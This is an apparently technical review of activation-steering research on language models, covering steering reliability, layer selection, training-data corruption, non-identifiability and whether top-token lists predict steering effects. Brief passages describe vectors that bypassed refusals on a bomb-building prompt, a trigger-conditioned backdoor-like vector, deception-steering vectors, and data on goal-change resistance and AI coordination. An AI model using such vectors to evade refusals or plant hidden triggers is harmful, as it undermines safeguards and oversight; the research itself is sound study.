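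They also tested each vector on prompts with an added instruction to show or suppress the trait. Datasets that were easy to steer without the instruction were mostly easy with it (rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), although steering had a weaker effect on average. Mostly the same datasets were easy to steer in both models, with a correlation of 0.77. Vectors transferred somewhat better between settings in which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is a drawback because people usually steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

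### What predicts success

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the training activations. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 of these datasets, computing vectors from seven prompt formats that differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples and an appended answer. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 29 to 43 per cent of test inputs, depending on the format. For individual datasets the share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent.

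Two measurements predicted which datasets would steer well. Each training pair $i$ gives a difference $\Delta_i$ between its two activations, and the steering vector $v$ is the average of these differences. One measurement is the cosine similarity between the $\Delta_i$ and $v$. Datasets where it was high showed larger steering effects and fewer inputs that moved opposite to the intended direction.

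The other is how well $v$ separates the two groups of activations. Projecting every activation onto the line through the two group means gives each one a single number. The discriminability index is

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}}$$

where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the two groups' means on that line and $s_+$ and $s_-$ their standard deviations. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a cut halfway between the means puts 31 per cent of activations on the wrong side when $d'$ is 1, 16 per cent when it is 2, and 0.6 per cent when it is 5.

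Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, also checked whether the size of the differences matters. Relative to their average, the lengths of the $\Delta_i$ varied about equally in good and bad datasets. What differed was how much the $\Delta_i$ cancelled out in the average. Taking the dot product of $v$ with its own definition gives

$$\|v\| = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|\Delta_i\| \cos(\Delta_i, v)$$

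so if the lengths are similar, the average cosine is roughly $\|v\|$ divided by the typical length of a difference. In the most steerable datasets the typical difference was about twice as long as $v$, which implies an average cosine of about 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees. In the least steerable ones it was more than four times as long, which implies an angle of over 75 degrees. Even a good steering vector is thus a rough summary of the pairs behind it.

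Most of these experiments added $v$ without rescaling it, so datasets with more cancellation were also steered less strongly. This could explain part of their smaller average effect. It doesn't explain why steering had the opposite of the intended effect on more of their inputs, since shortening a small steering vector doesn't change the sign of its effect.

Closer agreement between differences does not always mean a more reliable vector. When prompts began with an instruction, the differences agreed so closely that ten pairs were enough for a stable vector, but these vectors were no more reliable than those from other formats. The differences probably agreed because all the positive prompts shared one instruction and all the negative prompts another, so every difference contained the same contrast in wording. Agreement is therefore useful for comparing datasets in one format, but a poor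 guide to which format is best.

### Choosing a layer, and predicting single inputs

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tested $d'$ as a way to choose the layer. An exhaustive search over 22 layers and five strengths takes 110 runs for each behaviour, whereas $d'$ needs only the activations already used to compute the vector. They tried five behaviours on three newer models, including Qwen3.5-9B, and measured how much of the best layer's improvement the shortcut recovered:

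| Setting and source of the vector | Layer with highest $d'$ | Best of the top three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer token | 83% | 97% |
| Open-ended, average over response | 89% | 100% |
| Open-ended, last token before response | 80% | 99% |
| Open-ended, last token of response | 33% | 90% |

These are medians, and some cases were much worse. For hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, with the vector from the last token before the response, the layer with the highest $d'$ scored 0.44 out of 1, while the best layer scored 0.97. Hundia and colleagues didn't compare $d'$ with a simple rule such as always using a middle layer. If many layers work nearly as well as the best one, that rule might recover much of the gain too. Billa's logit-lens accuracy is another way to choose a layer that takes little compute, but it requires a known right answer that fits in one token.

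Predicting the result for a single input is harder. Hundia and colleagues fed each steered output back through the unsteered model and checked which side of the midpoint its activation fell on, a method that can only check an answer the model has already given. On multiple-choice questions, this check matched what the model actually did almost perfectly for the three behaviours with a $d'$ of roughly 5 to 10, but was close to chance for the two with a $d'$ of 1.7 to 2.5. Results were inconsistent in open-ended text.

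*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) proposes that the same vector acts differently on each input because inputs mix the target concept with other concepts in different proportions, while the average effect over many inputs stays measurable. According to *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), the Cylindrical paper's own test found almost no correlation (−0.034) between the similarity of difference vectors and the steering result on individual samples. Some failures can be detected in advance. Billa found that in 30 to 90 per cent of failures, the prompt's activation pointed against the steering direction from the start. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses the model's hidden states to predict whether a steering attempt will succeed before the model finishes its answer.

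### Errors in the training data

In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) corrupted the training pairs for six behaviours in three models. They found that steering mostly still worked when 10 to 20 per cent of the data was bad.

The arithmetic of averages explains most of this. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pairs is bad:

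| Corruption | Expected vector |
|---|---|
| Random text in place of both answers | $(1-\varepsilon)\,v$ |
| Positive and negative labels swapped | $(1-2\varepsilon)\,v$ |
| Pairs for another behaviour, with vector $w$ | $(1-\varepsilon)\,v + \varepsilon w$ |

Random text and swapped labels shorten the vector but don't change its direction. With 20 per cent of the labels swapped, the vector keeps 60 per cent of its length, and a larger strength setting makes up for the loss. This fits the measurements, in which both kinds of corruption reduced the vector's length much more than they changed its angle.

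Mixing in pairs for another behaviour changes the vector's direction, and this kind of contamination did the most damage. Anderson and colleagues mixed data on resisting changes to one's goals into data on coordinating with other AIs. The vectors for these two behaviours had a cosine similarity of −0.67. If the two vectors are equally long, a mixture with 30 per cent injected data gives a vector turned by about 24 degrees and nearly halved in length. The contaminated vector steered less well towards the intended behaviour and also promoted the injected one. Replacing the ordinary mean with a robust mean, which gives less weight to points far from the centre, removed most of the damage. The robust mean was less dependable when the two behaviours had similar vectors, as power-seeking and wealth-seeking did (0.77).

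Anderson and colleagues also deliberately rotated steering vectors by adding outliers directly to the activations. Performance fell fairly gradually as the angle of rotation grew, which suggests that a cone of directions steers in the intended way.

A sensible token list doesn't show that the dataset was labelled correctly. Swapping a fifth of the labels should mainly shorten the steering vector, and shortening a vector doesn't change how it ranks tokens, so the list should be nearly the same as one from clean data.

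### Do different vectors have the same effect?

Vectors much further apart than those in a cone can also work, which weakens the argument that the cone's centre is the true direction. The seven formats that Braun and colleagues tested gave vectors for the same behaviour with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, and no format clearly steered best. For many pairs of formats, steering success was correlated above 0.8 across datasets.

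The similarity holds on average, but the correlations between formats on individual inputs were mixed, and some were negative. Two vectors can each help 65 per cent of inputs, but not the same 65 per cent. In that case, their effects differ in a way that matters for identifying a cause.

Trained vectors allow a cleaner comparison because the training goal can stay fixed. In one task, Wang and colleagues trained a vector to make the model treat an invented codename as a function such as division by four. Retraining with other random seeds gave vectors with low cosine similarity to each other. An obvious alternative is the model's average activation on the real function minus its activation on the codename. This difference vector also worked well in early layers, but the learned vectors had little in common with it.

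*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports another case. Vectors from different question sets had cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 with one another. A vector from one more set, made up of reasoning problems, aligned with none of them but still changed behaviour on one of the other sets. This evidence is weaker, because this vector came from layer 3, and later layers could have turned it into something like the others.

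### The null-space argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that such cases are unavoidable. For a small push, adding $\alpha v$ changes the logits by about $\alpha J v$. Here $J$ is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the rate at which each logit changes with each coordinate of the state at the injection layer. Suppose there is a direction $n$ that the rest of the model ignores, so that $Jn = 0$. Then

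$$J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv$$

and $v + n$ has the same effect as $v$. The same holds for $v + 2n$ or $v - 5n$, so infinitely many vectors have one effect. The set of all such $n$ is the null space of $J$.

The algebra is correct for a single prompt, but $J$ changes with the prompt. A vector that never affects the output must therefore lie in the null space of $J$ for every prompt, and the proof doesn't show that such a vector exists. At the last layer, there normally isn't one. If the unembedding matrix has full rank, the only small addition that leaves the output unchanged is one along the current state $h$, which the final normalisation divides out. Since $h$ differs in direction between prompts, no fixed vector can be added at that layer without changing the output for some of them.

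Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that the null space makes up 94 per cent of dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 86 per cent in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. (Their own formula and counts give about 99 and 93 per cent.) But they based the estimate on the directions in which activations varied over 200 prompts, and activations from 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 directions, whatever the later layers do. Directions with little variation can also have a large influence. Massive activations, for instance, barely vary, but the model depends on them. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't verify the link between their estimate and the Jacobian.

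A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. Later layers probably respond much less to some directions than to others, so many vectors have nearly the same effect. Experiments are needed to check this.

### How strong are the experiments?

Venkatesh and Kurapath steered both models towards five traits, such as formality and politeness, and scored the outputs with classifiers. Their main test compared steering with $v$ to steering with $v$ plus a random vector orthogonal to it. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. Over ten random vectors, d averaged 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. With 100 prompts per condition, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.11 if the scores are independent, so the random vectors had no detectable effect.

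The random vectors may have been too small to have an effect. They had length 1, and the paper doesn't give the length of $v$. If $v$ has length 5, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by 11 degrees and lengthens it by 2 per cent. Finding no change would then show only that steering tolerates small errors, as the experiments on corrupted data also suggest.

The paper tested random vectors of the same length as $v$, but it measured their effect on logits instead of traits. Across the five traits, adding a random vector on top of $v$ moved Qwen's logits 0.85 to 1.05 times as far as $v$ had moved them, and Llama's 0.54 to 0.84 times as far. These ratios would be close to zero if later layers ignored most directions.

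Venkatesh and Kurapath draw the opposite conclusion from the same data. They divide the change from adding an orthogonal vector to $v$ by the change from replacing $v$ with a random vector of the same length. The ratio was below 1 in every case, which they take as a sign that orthogonal additions are unusually harmless. But the replacement is a bigger change to begin with. Adding the vector moves the state by $\|v\|$, while swapping one vector for another that is nearly orthogonal to it moves the state by $\sqrt{2}\,\|v\|$. If the logits respond equally to all directions, the ratio should be

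$$R = \frac{\|v\|}{\sqrt{2}\,\|v\|} \approx 0.71$$

Qwen's ratios were 0.67 to 0.73. Llama's were 0.47 to 0.68, which fits a model that responds to random directions, but less strongly than to $v$. Adding a large random vector could still change other features of the text without changing its formality. The main test can't show whether it does, because its random vectors were too short.

A second experiment compared the difference in means with the first principal component, the direction in which the activations for the same prompt pairs vary most. Cosine similarities between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet Cohen's d never exceeded about 0.25. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions, but the scores differed by only 0.19.

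The cosine's negative sign is arbitrary, because a principal component defines a line and the software can pick either direction along it. The cosine could as easily have been 0.54. However, the experiment added the vector with the sign the software picked. If $v$ made the text more positive, a vector pointing largely the other way should have made it more negative, unless the rest of that vector compensated. The simplest explanation for such similar scores is that neither vector changed the sentiment much.

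The comparisons lack the unsteered control that would rule this out. A sweep over steering strengths includes zero, and the paper reports that steering reliably shifted behaviour, but it gives no effect size for steered against unsteered text. Without that number, we can't tell whether both vectors work equally well or both hardly work.

One more result counts against the claim. When Venkatesh and Kurapath repeated the comparison between $v$ and its perturbed version in a test of different kinds of prompts, Cohen's d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the most familiar prompts. They attribute this to noisy classifiers. But Cohen's d divides by the spread of the scores, so for a given difference in averages, more noise should make it smaller.

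### Hundreds of orthogonal vectors that write code

An experiment from July 2024 is better evidence for non-uniqueness, because the experimenter searched directly for equivalent vectors. The model was Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions. The starting vector, at layer 8, made the model answer in Python code even when asked how to build a bomb. The experimenter then trained more vectors to produce the same activations at layer 16, keeping each one orthogonal to all the earlier ones.

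Roughly the first 800 vectors made the model write code, mostly in Python, even on prompts other than the one used in training. After that the effect became inconsistent, and later vectors mostly produced refusals or harmful answers. The first 800 clearly produced the same behaviour even though they were orthogonal to one another.

They aren't natural vectors, though. The original had length 7, while the new ones needed a length of about 20. The experimenter shortened some of them to 7, and the model refused as usual. One explanation is that there is a single true "code" direction $c$, and that each new vector contains a little of it. For orthogonal vectors, the squared cosines with any fixed direction can't add up to more than 1:

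$$\sum_i \cos^2(v_i, c) \le 1$$

If 800 vectors share $c$ equally, each has a cosine of at most 0.035 with it. At length 20, each then has a component of at most 0.7 along $c$, which the original vector would match with a cosine of only 0.1.

A simple push along one direction, $c$, doesn't explain why the length of the vectors matters. Averaging vectors preserves their shared push along $c$, so the average of the first 20 should have produced code, but it produced a refusal. Averages did produce code once the experimenter scaled them back up to the length of a single vector.

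The same inequality holds when $c$ is the unembedding vector of a token such as "python". Whatever the explanation for these vectors, any one token can therefore have a cosine of 0.1 or more with at most 100 of the 800. A random direction's best match among the model's roughly 152,000 tokens would also have a cosine of about 0.1. So in a cosine ranking, no single token could stand out above chance for most of the vectors, even though all of them make the model write code. The top tokens might still be different programming words for different vectors, and a reader would recognise the theme. The experimenter didn't publish token lists, so this remains untested.

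### What the list can include

The scores in a token list depend on the whole vector, including any part that doesn't contribute to the behaviour. Suppose $v = c + n$, where $c$ causes the behaviour and later layers cancel the effect of $n$. Apart from a common scale factor, each token's score is the sum of its scores for $c$ and $n$. If $n$ is long, the top of the list may consist of tokens whose logits never rise, because the projection doesn't include the later layers' cancellation of $n$. Someone else could find $c + n'$, which produces the same behaviour but a completely different list, and the cause might not be identifiable from either list.

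The room for this depends on the layer. At the last layer, no later layer can cancel $n$, so two vectors that have the same effect on every prompt must be nearly identical, and so must their lists. At layer 8 of a 24-layer model, there is plenty of room. The 800 code vectors had nothing in common at layer 8, but they produced similar activations at layer 16 because the search required it. Reading the change at layer 16 would therefore have given similar lists for all of them.

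Difference-in-means vectors are more constrained than vectors from an open-ended search, because they come from states that the model produces. But the choice of prompts still affects them, as the seven formats show. Refusal also has several distinct difference-in-means directions. A researcher can check how much the token list depends on such choices by recomputing the vector with other prompts, formats or random seeds. Unless all the versions share the same confound, tokens that keep appearing are better candidates for the cause than tokens that appear only once, which are more likely to come from $n$.

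## Do a direction's top tokens predict what steering with it will do?

A vector's top tokens predict its steering effect well when the experimenter builds the vector around a single answer and adds it near the end of the model, but poorly when the vector represents a whole task and is added earlier. This difference explains much of the apparent contradiction between two studies from April 2026. Billa found that the logit lens's accuracy predicts where steering will succeed, while Nadaf found vectors that steer almost perfectly but project to incoherent tokens. Both studies' main measurement applies the lens to the model's unsteered activations rather than to the vector itself.

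### A strong correlation for one-word answers

Billa ran the lens on prompts with one-word answers and recorded how often the right answer ranked first at each layer. The steering vector was the difference in means between prompts with one chosen answer, such as "Spanish", and the rest. Adding this vector to the other prompts should make "Spanish" more likely, so Billa measured success by how much its probability rose.

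Across concepts including arithmetic, geography and analogies, the rank correlation between lens accuracy and steering effect was 0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero. These concepts differed in prompt format and in the number of possible answers. Billa therefore wrote 25 sets of prompts, each with consistent templates, two possible answers (such as metal or wood) and about 22 items per answer. With these controls, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91.

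Many of the controlled concepts had a lens accuracy near zero and hardly responded to steering at all. Leaving them out weakens the correlation considerably in two of the five models. The number of concepts is in brackets:

| Model | All controlled concepts | Lens accuracy above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.86 (23) | 0.50 (9) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 (24) | 0.52 (12) |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.86 (23) | 0.93 (10) |
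| Qwen-7B | 0.90 (23) | 0.86 (13) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 (23) | 0.84 (14) |

With nine or twelve concepts, a correlation of about 0.5 could be chance. The strong correlations in the other models may also reflect the concepts more than the vectors. Lens accuracy in Gemma correlated with steering in Llama at 0.88, almost as high as the 0.91 for Llama's own lens. The two models have different unembedding matrices, so the more likely cause is a property of the prompts used with both, such as how strongly they call for a one-word answer.

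Lens accuracy also tends to be higher when the model can do the task. At the best layer in Gemma, it was between 0.47 and 0.95 on prompts that the model answered correctly, and at most 0.17 on the rest. Nadaf found correlations of 0.73 to 0.87 between a model's accuracy without worked examples and its accuracy under steering. A model's accuracy on the task might therefore predict how well steering works about as well as the lens does.

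In Gemma, lens accuracy and steering effect both rise towards the end of the model, so depth accounts for part of their correlation across layers. Pooled over the five original concepts, that correlation was 0.78, and the partial correlation controlling for layer number was 0.51. For geography alone, the correlation was no longer significant after controlling for layer number. Always steering at the second-to-last layer would have achieved at least 99 per cent of the best available effect for three of the concepts, 92 per cent for arithmetic and 79 per cent for geography. Choosing the layer with the highest lens accuracy, excluding the last layer, achieved over 99 per cent for all five. The lens therefore improves on a fixed rule, but usually not by much.

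### Projecting the vector itself

Billa also projected the steering vectors onto the vocabulary, which is much closer to what people do when they read a token list. Across three models, the target answer's score in the projection had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.84 with the steering effect. Billa gives further details for ten concepts in Gemma:

| Concept | Target's rank in the list | Vector length | Rise in target's probability |
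|---|---|---|---|
| Metal or wood | 1 | 132.8 | 0.167 |
| Solid or liquid | 1 | 117.2 | 0.146 |
| Day or night | 1 | 97.1 | 0.064 |
| Singular or plural | 1 | 38.4 | 0.050 |
| Geography | 3 | 98.0 | 0.240 |
| Europe or Asia | 3 | 112.5 | 0.198 |
| Mammal or bird | 8 | 57.8 | 0.132 |
| Arithmetic | 21 | 149.0 | 0.118 |
| Even or odd | 15,198 | 13.9 | 0.006 |
| Natural or artificial | 220,916 | 2.4 | 0.000 |

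The list separates the eight vectors that worked from the two that didn't. But among those eight, a higher rank didn't mean a larger effect, and the four targets ranked first all gained less than the targets for geography and continents. The vector's length predicted the steering effect better, with a rank correlation of about 0.68 across the ten concepts, compared with about 0.42 for the target's position in the list. Projection divides out a vector's length but steering doesn't, so the "even or odd" vector may have failed both because it was short and because it pointed at the wrong tokens.

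Billa explains the results by treating the output as roughly linear, so that the logits for a steered state are the old logits plus the projection of the vector. This argument concerns the direct path, so it should work best near the end of the model, where Billa's factual vectors worked. Adding a "Paris" vector at layer 22 of Gemma's 26 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", while the same procedure at layer 13 changed nothing.

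Refusal did not follow this pattern. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, Billa's refusal vectors had strong effects from the middle layer onward, although the sample answers come from layer 13. Billa predicted these effects from how well the activations separated 40 harmful prompts from 40 harmless ones, not from the lens. Across the eight layers tested, this separation had a correlation of 0.945 with the steering effect. The result supports using separability to choose a layer, but it isn't evidence that a refusal vector's tokens predict its effect.

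### Function vectors with meaningless lists

Nadaf extracted function vectors for 12 tasks, such as giving antonyms, plurals or capital cities, from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each vector was the mean activation on 15 prompts with worked examples minus the mean on the same 15 questions without examples. Nadaf then added the vector at the last token of new prompts, tried different layers and strengths from 0.5 to 5, and kept the best result. Accuracy was between 85 and 100 per cent for plurals and between 82 and 98 per cent for the past tense.

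A reader could not have guessed this from the token lists. The past-tense vector in Llama, for example, projected to "deo", "aber" and "aday". Depending on the model, an average of 0.3 to 3.5 per cent of the top 50 tokens were right answers to any question in the task, which is fewer than two tokens per list. This count would miss grammatical terms, which would also have revealed the task, but the sample lists don't contain those either. The task of naming a word's first letter was a partial exception. About 82 per cent of the top tokens for its vector in Llama were single characters, so a reader might have guessed it.

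These lists are Nadaf's strongest evidence against reading vectors as tokens. The paper's main comparison, however, is between steering and the lens's accuracy on unsteered prompts. Nadaf counted a task as decodable if, at some layer, the right first token was in the lens's top ten for more than 10 per cent of prompts. The same threshold applied to steering accuracy:

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
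|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens doesn't find it | 10 | 1 |

The most striking of the ten cases is naming capitals in the base version of Llama. Steering reached 88 per cent with the best of eight prompt templates and averaged 66.5 per cent across them, while the lens never exceeded 5.6 per cent. Nadaf states that steering matched or beat the lens for every task and model, but the paper's full results show the lens ahead in 12 of the 72 combinations. Six of those 12 involve reversing a sentence's sentiment, a task for which Nadaf measured lens accuracy differently.

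### What the undecodable cases show

At the last layer, the lens gives the model's actual ranking of next tokens. If the right answer is missing there, the unsteered model wasn't going to output it. In seven of the ten cases, the model's accuracy without examples was below 10 per cent. Steering made the model perform a task it had not been performing, so the answer's absence from the unsteered activations is unsurprising.

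The other three cases all come from the first-letter task, and the scoring may be responsible for them. Nadaf counted a steered answer as correct if the expected text appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, so a model that merely repeated "apple" would be counted as having answered "a".

One of Nadaf's two further checks for hidden answers was a simple tuned lens, which rescaled and shifted each coordinate of a layer's activations to bring them closer to the model's final state. Of the 14 cases that were undecodable by a slightly different count, 13 remained so. But that final state came from the same unsteered run, so a perfect correction would reproduce the model's own prediction, which already lacked the answer. The check was therefore very unlikely to find it.

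The same correction had little effect on the function vectors' own lists, where the average share of right answers in the top 50 rose from 1.8 to 2.3 per cent. This result is more relevant to token readings, although a map fitted to whole activations may not suit differences between activations.

The other check used a nonlinear probe, a small neural network trained to predict the answer from unsteered activations. Nadaf tested it on questions outside its training data and compared it with a control network trained on shuffled answers. The probe recovered information in five of the ten cases. The clearest case was the first-letter task in the instruction-tuned Gemma, where the right letter was in the probe's top ten for 91 per cent of prompts and in the control's for 35 per cent.

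Nadaf considers the remaining five cases the strongest evidence that steering can work without any decodable answer. Three of them involve naming an object's colour. The answers include only about eight colours, so a top-ten list can hold them all. Even the control network scored between 88 and 99 per cent, which left little room for a real signal to show up.

The probe also failed where the answer was available. For plurals in the base version of Gemma, the lens put the right token in its top ten for 80 per cent of prompts, but the probe never did. Most questions in that task have an answer that no other question shares, so the probe had to produce words that appeared rarely or never in its training data. The probe's failure on synonyms in Mistral, another of the five cases, is therefore weak evidence that the information was absent.

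### Why both results can hold

The two recipes produce different kinds of vector. Suppose the state just before an answer contains a part $a_i$ that promotes the answer to question $i$. Billa's target prompts all have the same answer, so its contribution $a$ survives the averaging. Nadaf's prompts have many different answers:

$$v_{\text{answer}} \approx a - \bar b, \qquad v_{\text{task}} \approx \tau + \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{15} a_i$$

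Here $\bar b$ is the average contribution of the other answers in Billa's prompts, and $\tau$ is what the worked examples all add. Projecting $v_{\text{answer}}$ from a late layer should put the target near the top of the token list. In $v_{\text{task}}$, each answer has only a fifteenth of its original strength, and the answers are of little use anyway, since adding a little "Paris" and a little "Rome" doesn't help with a question about Japan.

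A useful $\tau$ has to make later layers work out the answer to the new question, so there must be enough layers after it. In Nadaf's experiments, the best layers for steering were often very early for the undecodable tasks. Averaged over all tasks, they were around layer 11 of 32 in Llama, 13 of 32 in Mistral and 21 of 42 in Gemma. A vector added at these average depths can change over at least half the model's layers before it reaches the output.

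The measures of success also differ. Billa measured only the probability of one token at the next position, a probability computed by the same output head that defines the lens. Nadaf accepted an answer anywhere in a short continuation. A vector that made the model write "It is Paris" would count as a success for Nadaf but could score close to zero on Billa's measure.

Billa's steering may also have failed at middle layers partly because it was too weak. In the Paris demonstration, Billa added the vector at its natural length, whereas Nadaf searched for the best strength, up to five times the natural length. A stronger vector might have had some effect at layer 13 too.

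### Features that detect and features that steer

One of Billa's side experiments shows that steering can have little effect even at a layer where a direction separates two groups of prompts well. A linear classifier distinguished target prompts from the others with over 93 per cent accuracy at every layer of Gemma. For sequences such as the days of the week, steering at the layer where the classifier was most accurate raised the target's probability by only 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the layer where steering worked best.

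Sparse autoencoders show a similar gap. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Nadaf cites 2025 work by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, which found that features that detect a concept in the input rarely also steer the output towards it. A token list is evidence about a feature's effect on the output, so a feature could respond reliably to legal text and still have a meaningless list if the model uses it to interpret the input rather than to choose legal words.

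### The difference between Mistral and the other models

Nadaf also applied the lens after steering, which comes closer to showing how a vector acts. Adding the colour vector to the instruction-tuned Mistral raised the lens's best top-ten accuracy from 1 to 92 per cent. In the base version of Llama, top-ten accuracy for naming capitals stayed below 8 per cent at every later layer. Nadaf proposes that Mistral's vectors write answers into the residual stream, while those in Llama and Gemma alter later processing without leaving readable answers.

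The Llama figures appear to conflict, because steering reached 88 per cent with the best template, yet the right first token was almost never in the lens's top ten. The lens and the output are the same at the last layer, so if the steered model's next token is the right answer, that token must rank first there. Either the model usually began with something else, such as a quotation mark, or the lens test checked for a different version of the token, such as one without a leading space. Some of the difference between model families could therefore come from formatting and tokenisation.

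The pattern also varies within Mistral, where the lens's accuracy rose by about 99 percentage points for plurals but by only 8 for capitals. In Llama, tasks with larger changes in lens accuracy also had higher steering accuracy, with a correlation of 0.84 in the base model. It seems more likely that the mechanism varies by task than that each model family has a single one.

### Do tied models have more predictive lists?

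Both studies include tied and untied models. Neither set out to test weight tying, but their results allow a rough comparison:

| Measure | Gemma (tied) | Untied models |
|---|---|---|
| Billa: correlation of lens accuracy with steering | 0.86 | Pythia-2.8B 0.86, Llama 0.91 |
| Billa: correlation of target's projection score with steering | 0.73 | Pythia-2.8B 0.84 |
| Nadaf: undecodable but steerable cases | 2 of 24 | Llama 5 of 24, Mistral 3 of 24 |
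| Nadaf: right answers among vector's top 50 tokens | 1.4–1.7% | Llama 0.3–0.4%, Mistral 3.4–3.5% |

Tying the embeddings has no consistent advantage here. Gemma has the fewest undecodable cases, but it was also better than the base version of Llama at tasks such as naming capitals without examples, and better task performance alone would reduce the number of such cases.

The last row is harder to interpret because vocabulary sizes differ. Gemma has about eight times as many tokens as Mistral, so a random list of 50 would contain about an eighth as many right answers. Relative to chance, Gemma's lists contain the most answers. This may be because tied models echo input tokens. The worked examples contain answers to other questions, attention can copy parts of their input vectors to the last position, and a tied model's unembedding matrix would map those parts back to the same words. If so,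 the extra answers in Gemma's lists would come from the prompts and would not make the lists better predictors of steering.

### Lists that match the behaviour, and lists that don't

Wang and colleagues found some agreement between top-token lists and behaviour within a single task. They extracted risk and safety vectors from adapters at layers 20 to 29 of Gemma 3 12B and judged by hand how many of each vector's top ten tokens were on topic. The share fell roughly as the adapters' effectiveness did. Vectors they trained directly had fewer on-topic tokens, though still many.

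Wang and colleagues' vectors for disguised cities and functions had unreadable token lists, and where they added the vectors suggests why. They added the trained risk vectors at the last token before the answer, where the direct path leads to the answer's logits. They added the trained city and function vectors earlier in the prompt, at the codename, where the direct path leads only to a prediction of the next token. Any effect on the answer has to pass through attention, which the projection doesn't include. The meaningless Tokyo list came from an adapter instead of a trained vector, but information about the disguised city would have to take a similar route.

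Wang and colleagues also trained a vector to make the model choose risky options only when a trigger phrase was present, and it did so almost perfectly on new examples like those in training. No list of top tokens could describe this effect, because the vector and its projection onto the vocabulary were the same on every prompt, while the behaviour depended on the trigger. The effect disappeared when they restored the last token's original attention queries in all layers, so the vector apparently worked by changing what the last token attended to.

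The token lists that Xenos and colleagues published for surprise can be set beside each method's success with emotions in Gemma-2-9B. The score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how strongly the text expresses the target emotion, provided that it stays fluent and on task:

| Method | Top tokens for surprise | Average emotion score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | | 23.2 |
| Angular Steering | MENAFN, tears, Tears | 27.2 |
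| Principal components | disappeared, murdered, washable | 77.5 |
| Difference in means | wow, trembling, prelude | 78.9 |
| Contrastive covariance | suddenly, shocking, unexpectedly | 89.4 |

The highest-scoring method has the best list, and the lowest-scoring method has the list that starts with a news service. But the method with the list "disappeared, murdered, washable" scores almost as high as the one whose list begins with "wow". The comparison is loose because the scores are averages over several emotions, while the lists are for surprise alone. Angular Steering's list is also harder to compare with the others because the method rotates activations instead of adding a vector.

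For a concept about dates in computer code, the difference-in-means vector in Qwen3-8B projected to "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests". The contrastive covariance vector projected to "=datetime", "_utc" and ".strftime". The second list fits the concept better, and the method behind it also steered better in all of the paper's tests. A clear list is some evidence that a vector is free of unrelated content. The surprise vectors show that an odd list is weaker evidence that steering will fail.

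### Removing the tokens from the vector

A more direct test is to delete the listed tokens from the vector and see whether it still steers. Gupta (2026), in *The Depth of Deception Steering*, gives the mathematics of this test for vectors that make a model more or less deceptive, but reports no experiments. Gupta credits a 2024 code repository by Hugh van Deventer with a related test for sentiment.

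Choose a set of tokens $T$, such as "lie", "trick" and "honest", and multiply each token's unembedding row, coordinate by coordinate, by the gains $g$ of the final normalisation. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix $A$. The part of $v$ that has no direct effect on these tokens is

$$v_\perp = v - A^{+}A\,v$$

where $A^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $A$. Then $A v_\perp = 0$, and $v_\perp$ is the closest vector to $v$ with this property. Leaving out the gains would remove the wrong directions. Gupta's version also corrects for the way the normalisation responds to a change in the state's length, which depends on the prompt. Without that correction, the chosen tokens' logits can still change a little because the normalisation rescales the old logits.

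The experimenter steers with both vectors and compares the changes in behaviour:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{effect of } v_\perp}{\text{effect of } v}$$

A value near 1 means steering hardly depended on the chosen tokens' directions, and a value near 0 means it did. $T$ can't include the whole vocabulary, because the unembedding rows normally span the space and removing them all would leave only the zero vector. Some related tokens will therefore always be left. Removing "lie" doesn't fully remove "lying", "Lie" or the equivalent words in other languages, so the result should be checked with several token sets.

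A high value is less impressive than it looks, because the top tokens usually make up little of the vector. Suppose ten tokens have orthogonal directions, each with a cosine similarity of 0.08 to $v$. Together they account for $10 \times 0.08^2 = 6.4$ per cent of its squared length, and removing them leaves a vector 97 per cent as long. Most ways of steering would still work after such a small change. Removing ten random directions as a control would show how much the choice of tokens matters.

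Later layers can also restore the tokens that the projection removed. For a small push, the change in the logits of the tokens in $T$ is approximately proportional to

$$A(I + M)\,v_\perp = A M v_\perp$$

where $M$ describes how the later layers respond. The direct term is zero, but the response need not be. For example, let the token "no" have the row (1, 0), all gains be 1, and $v = (1, 1)$. Removing the token leaves $v_\perp = (0, 1)$. If a later layer copies the second coordinate into the first, the final state moves by (1, 1) and the logit of "no" rises by 1, ignoring the normalisation's rescaling. The original vector would have raised it by 2. Half the effect survives on a token that $v_\perp$ cannot promote directly.

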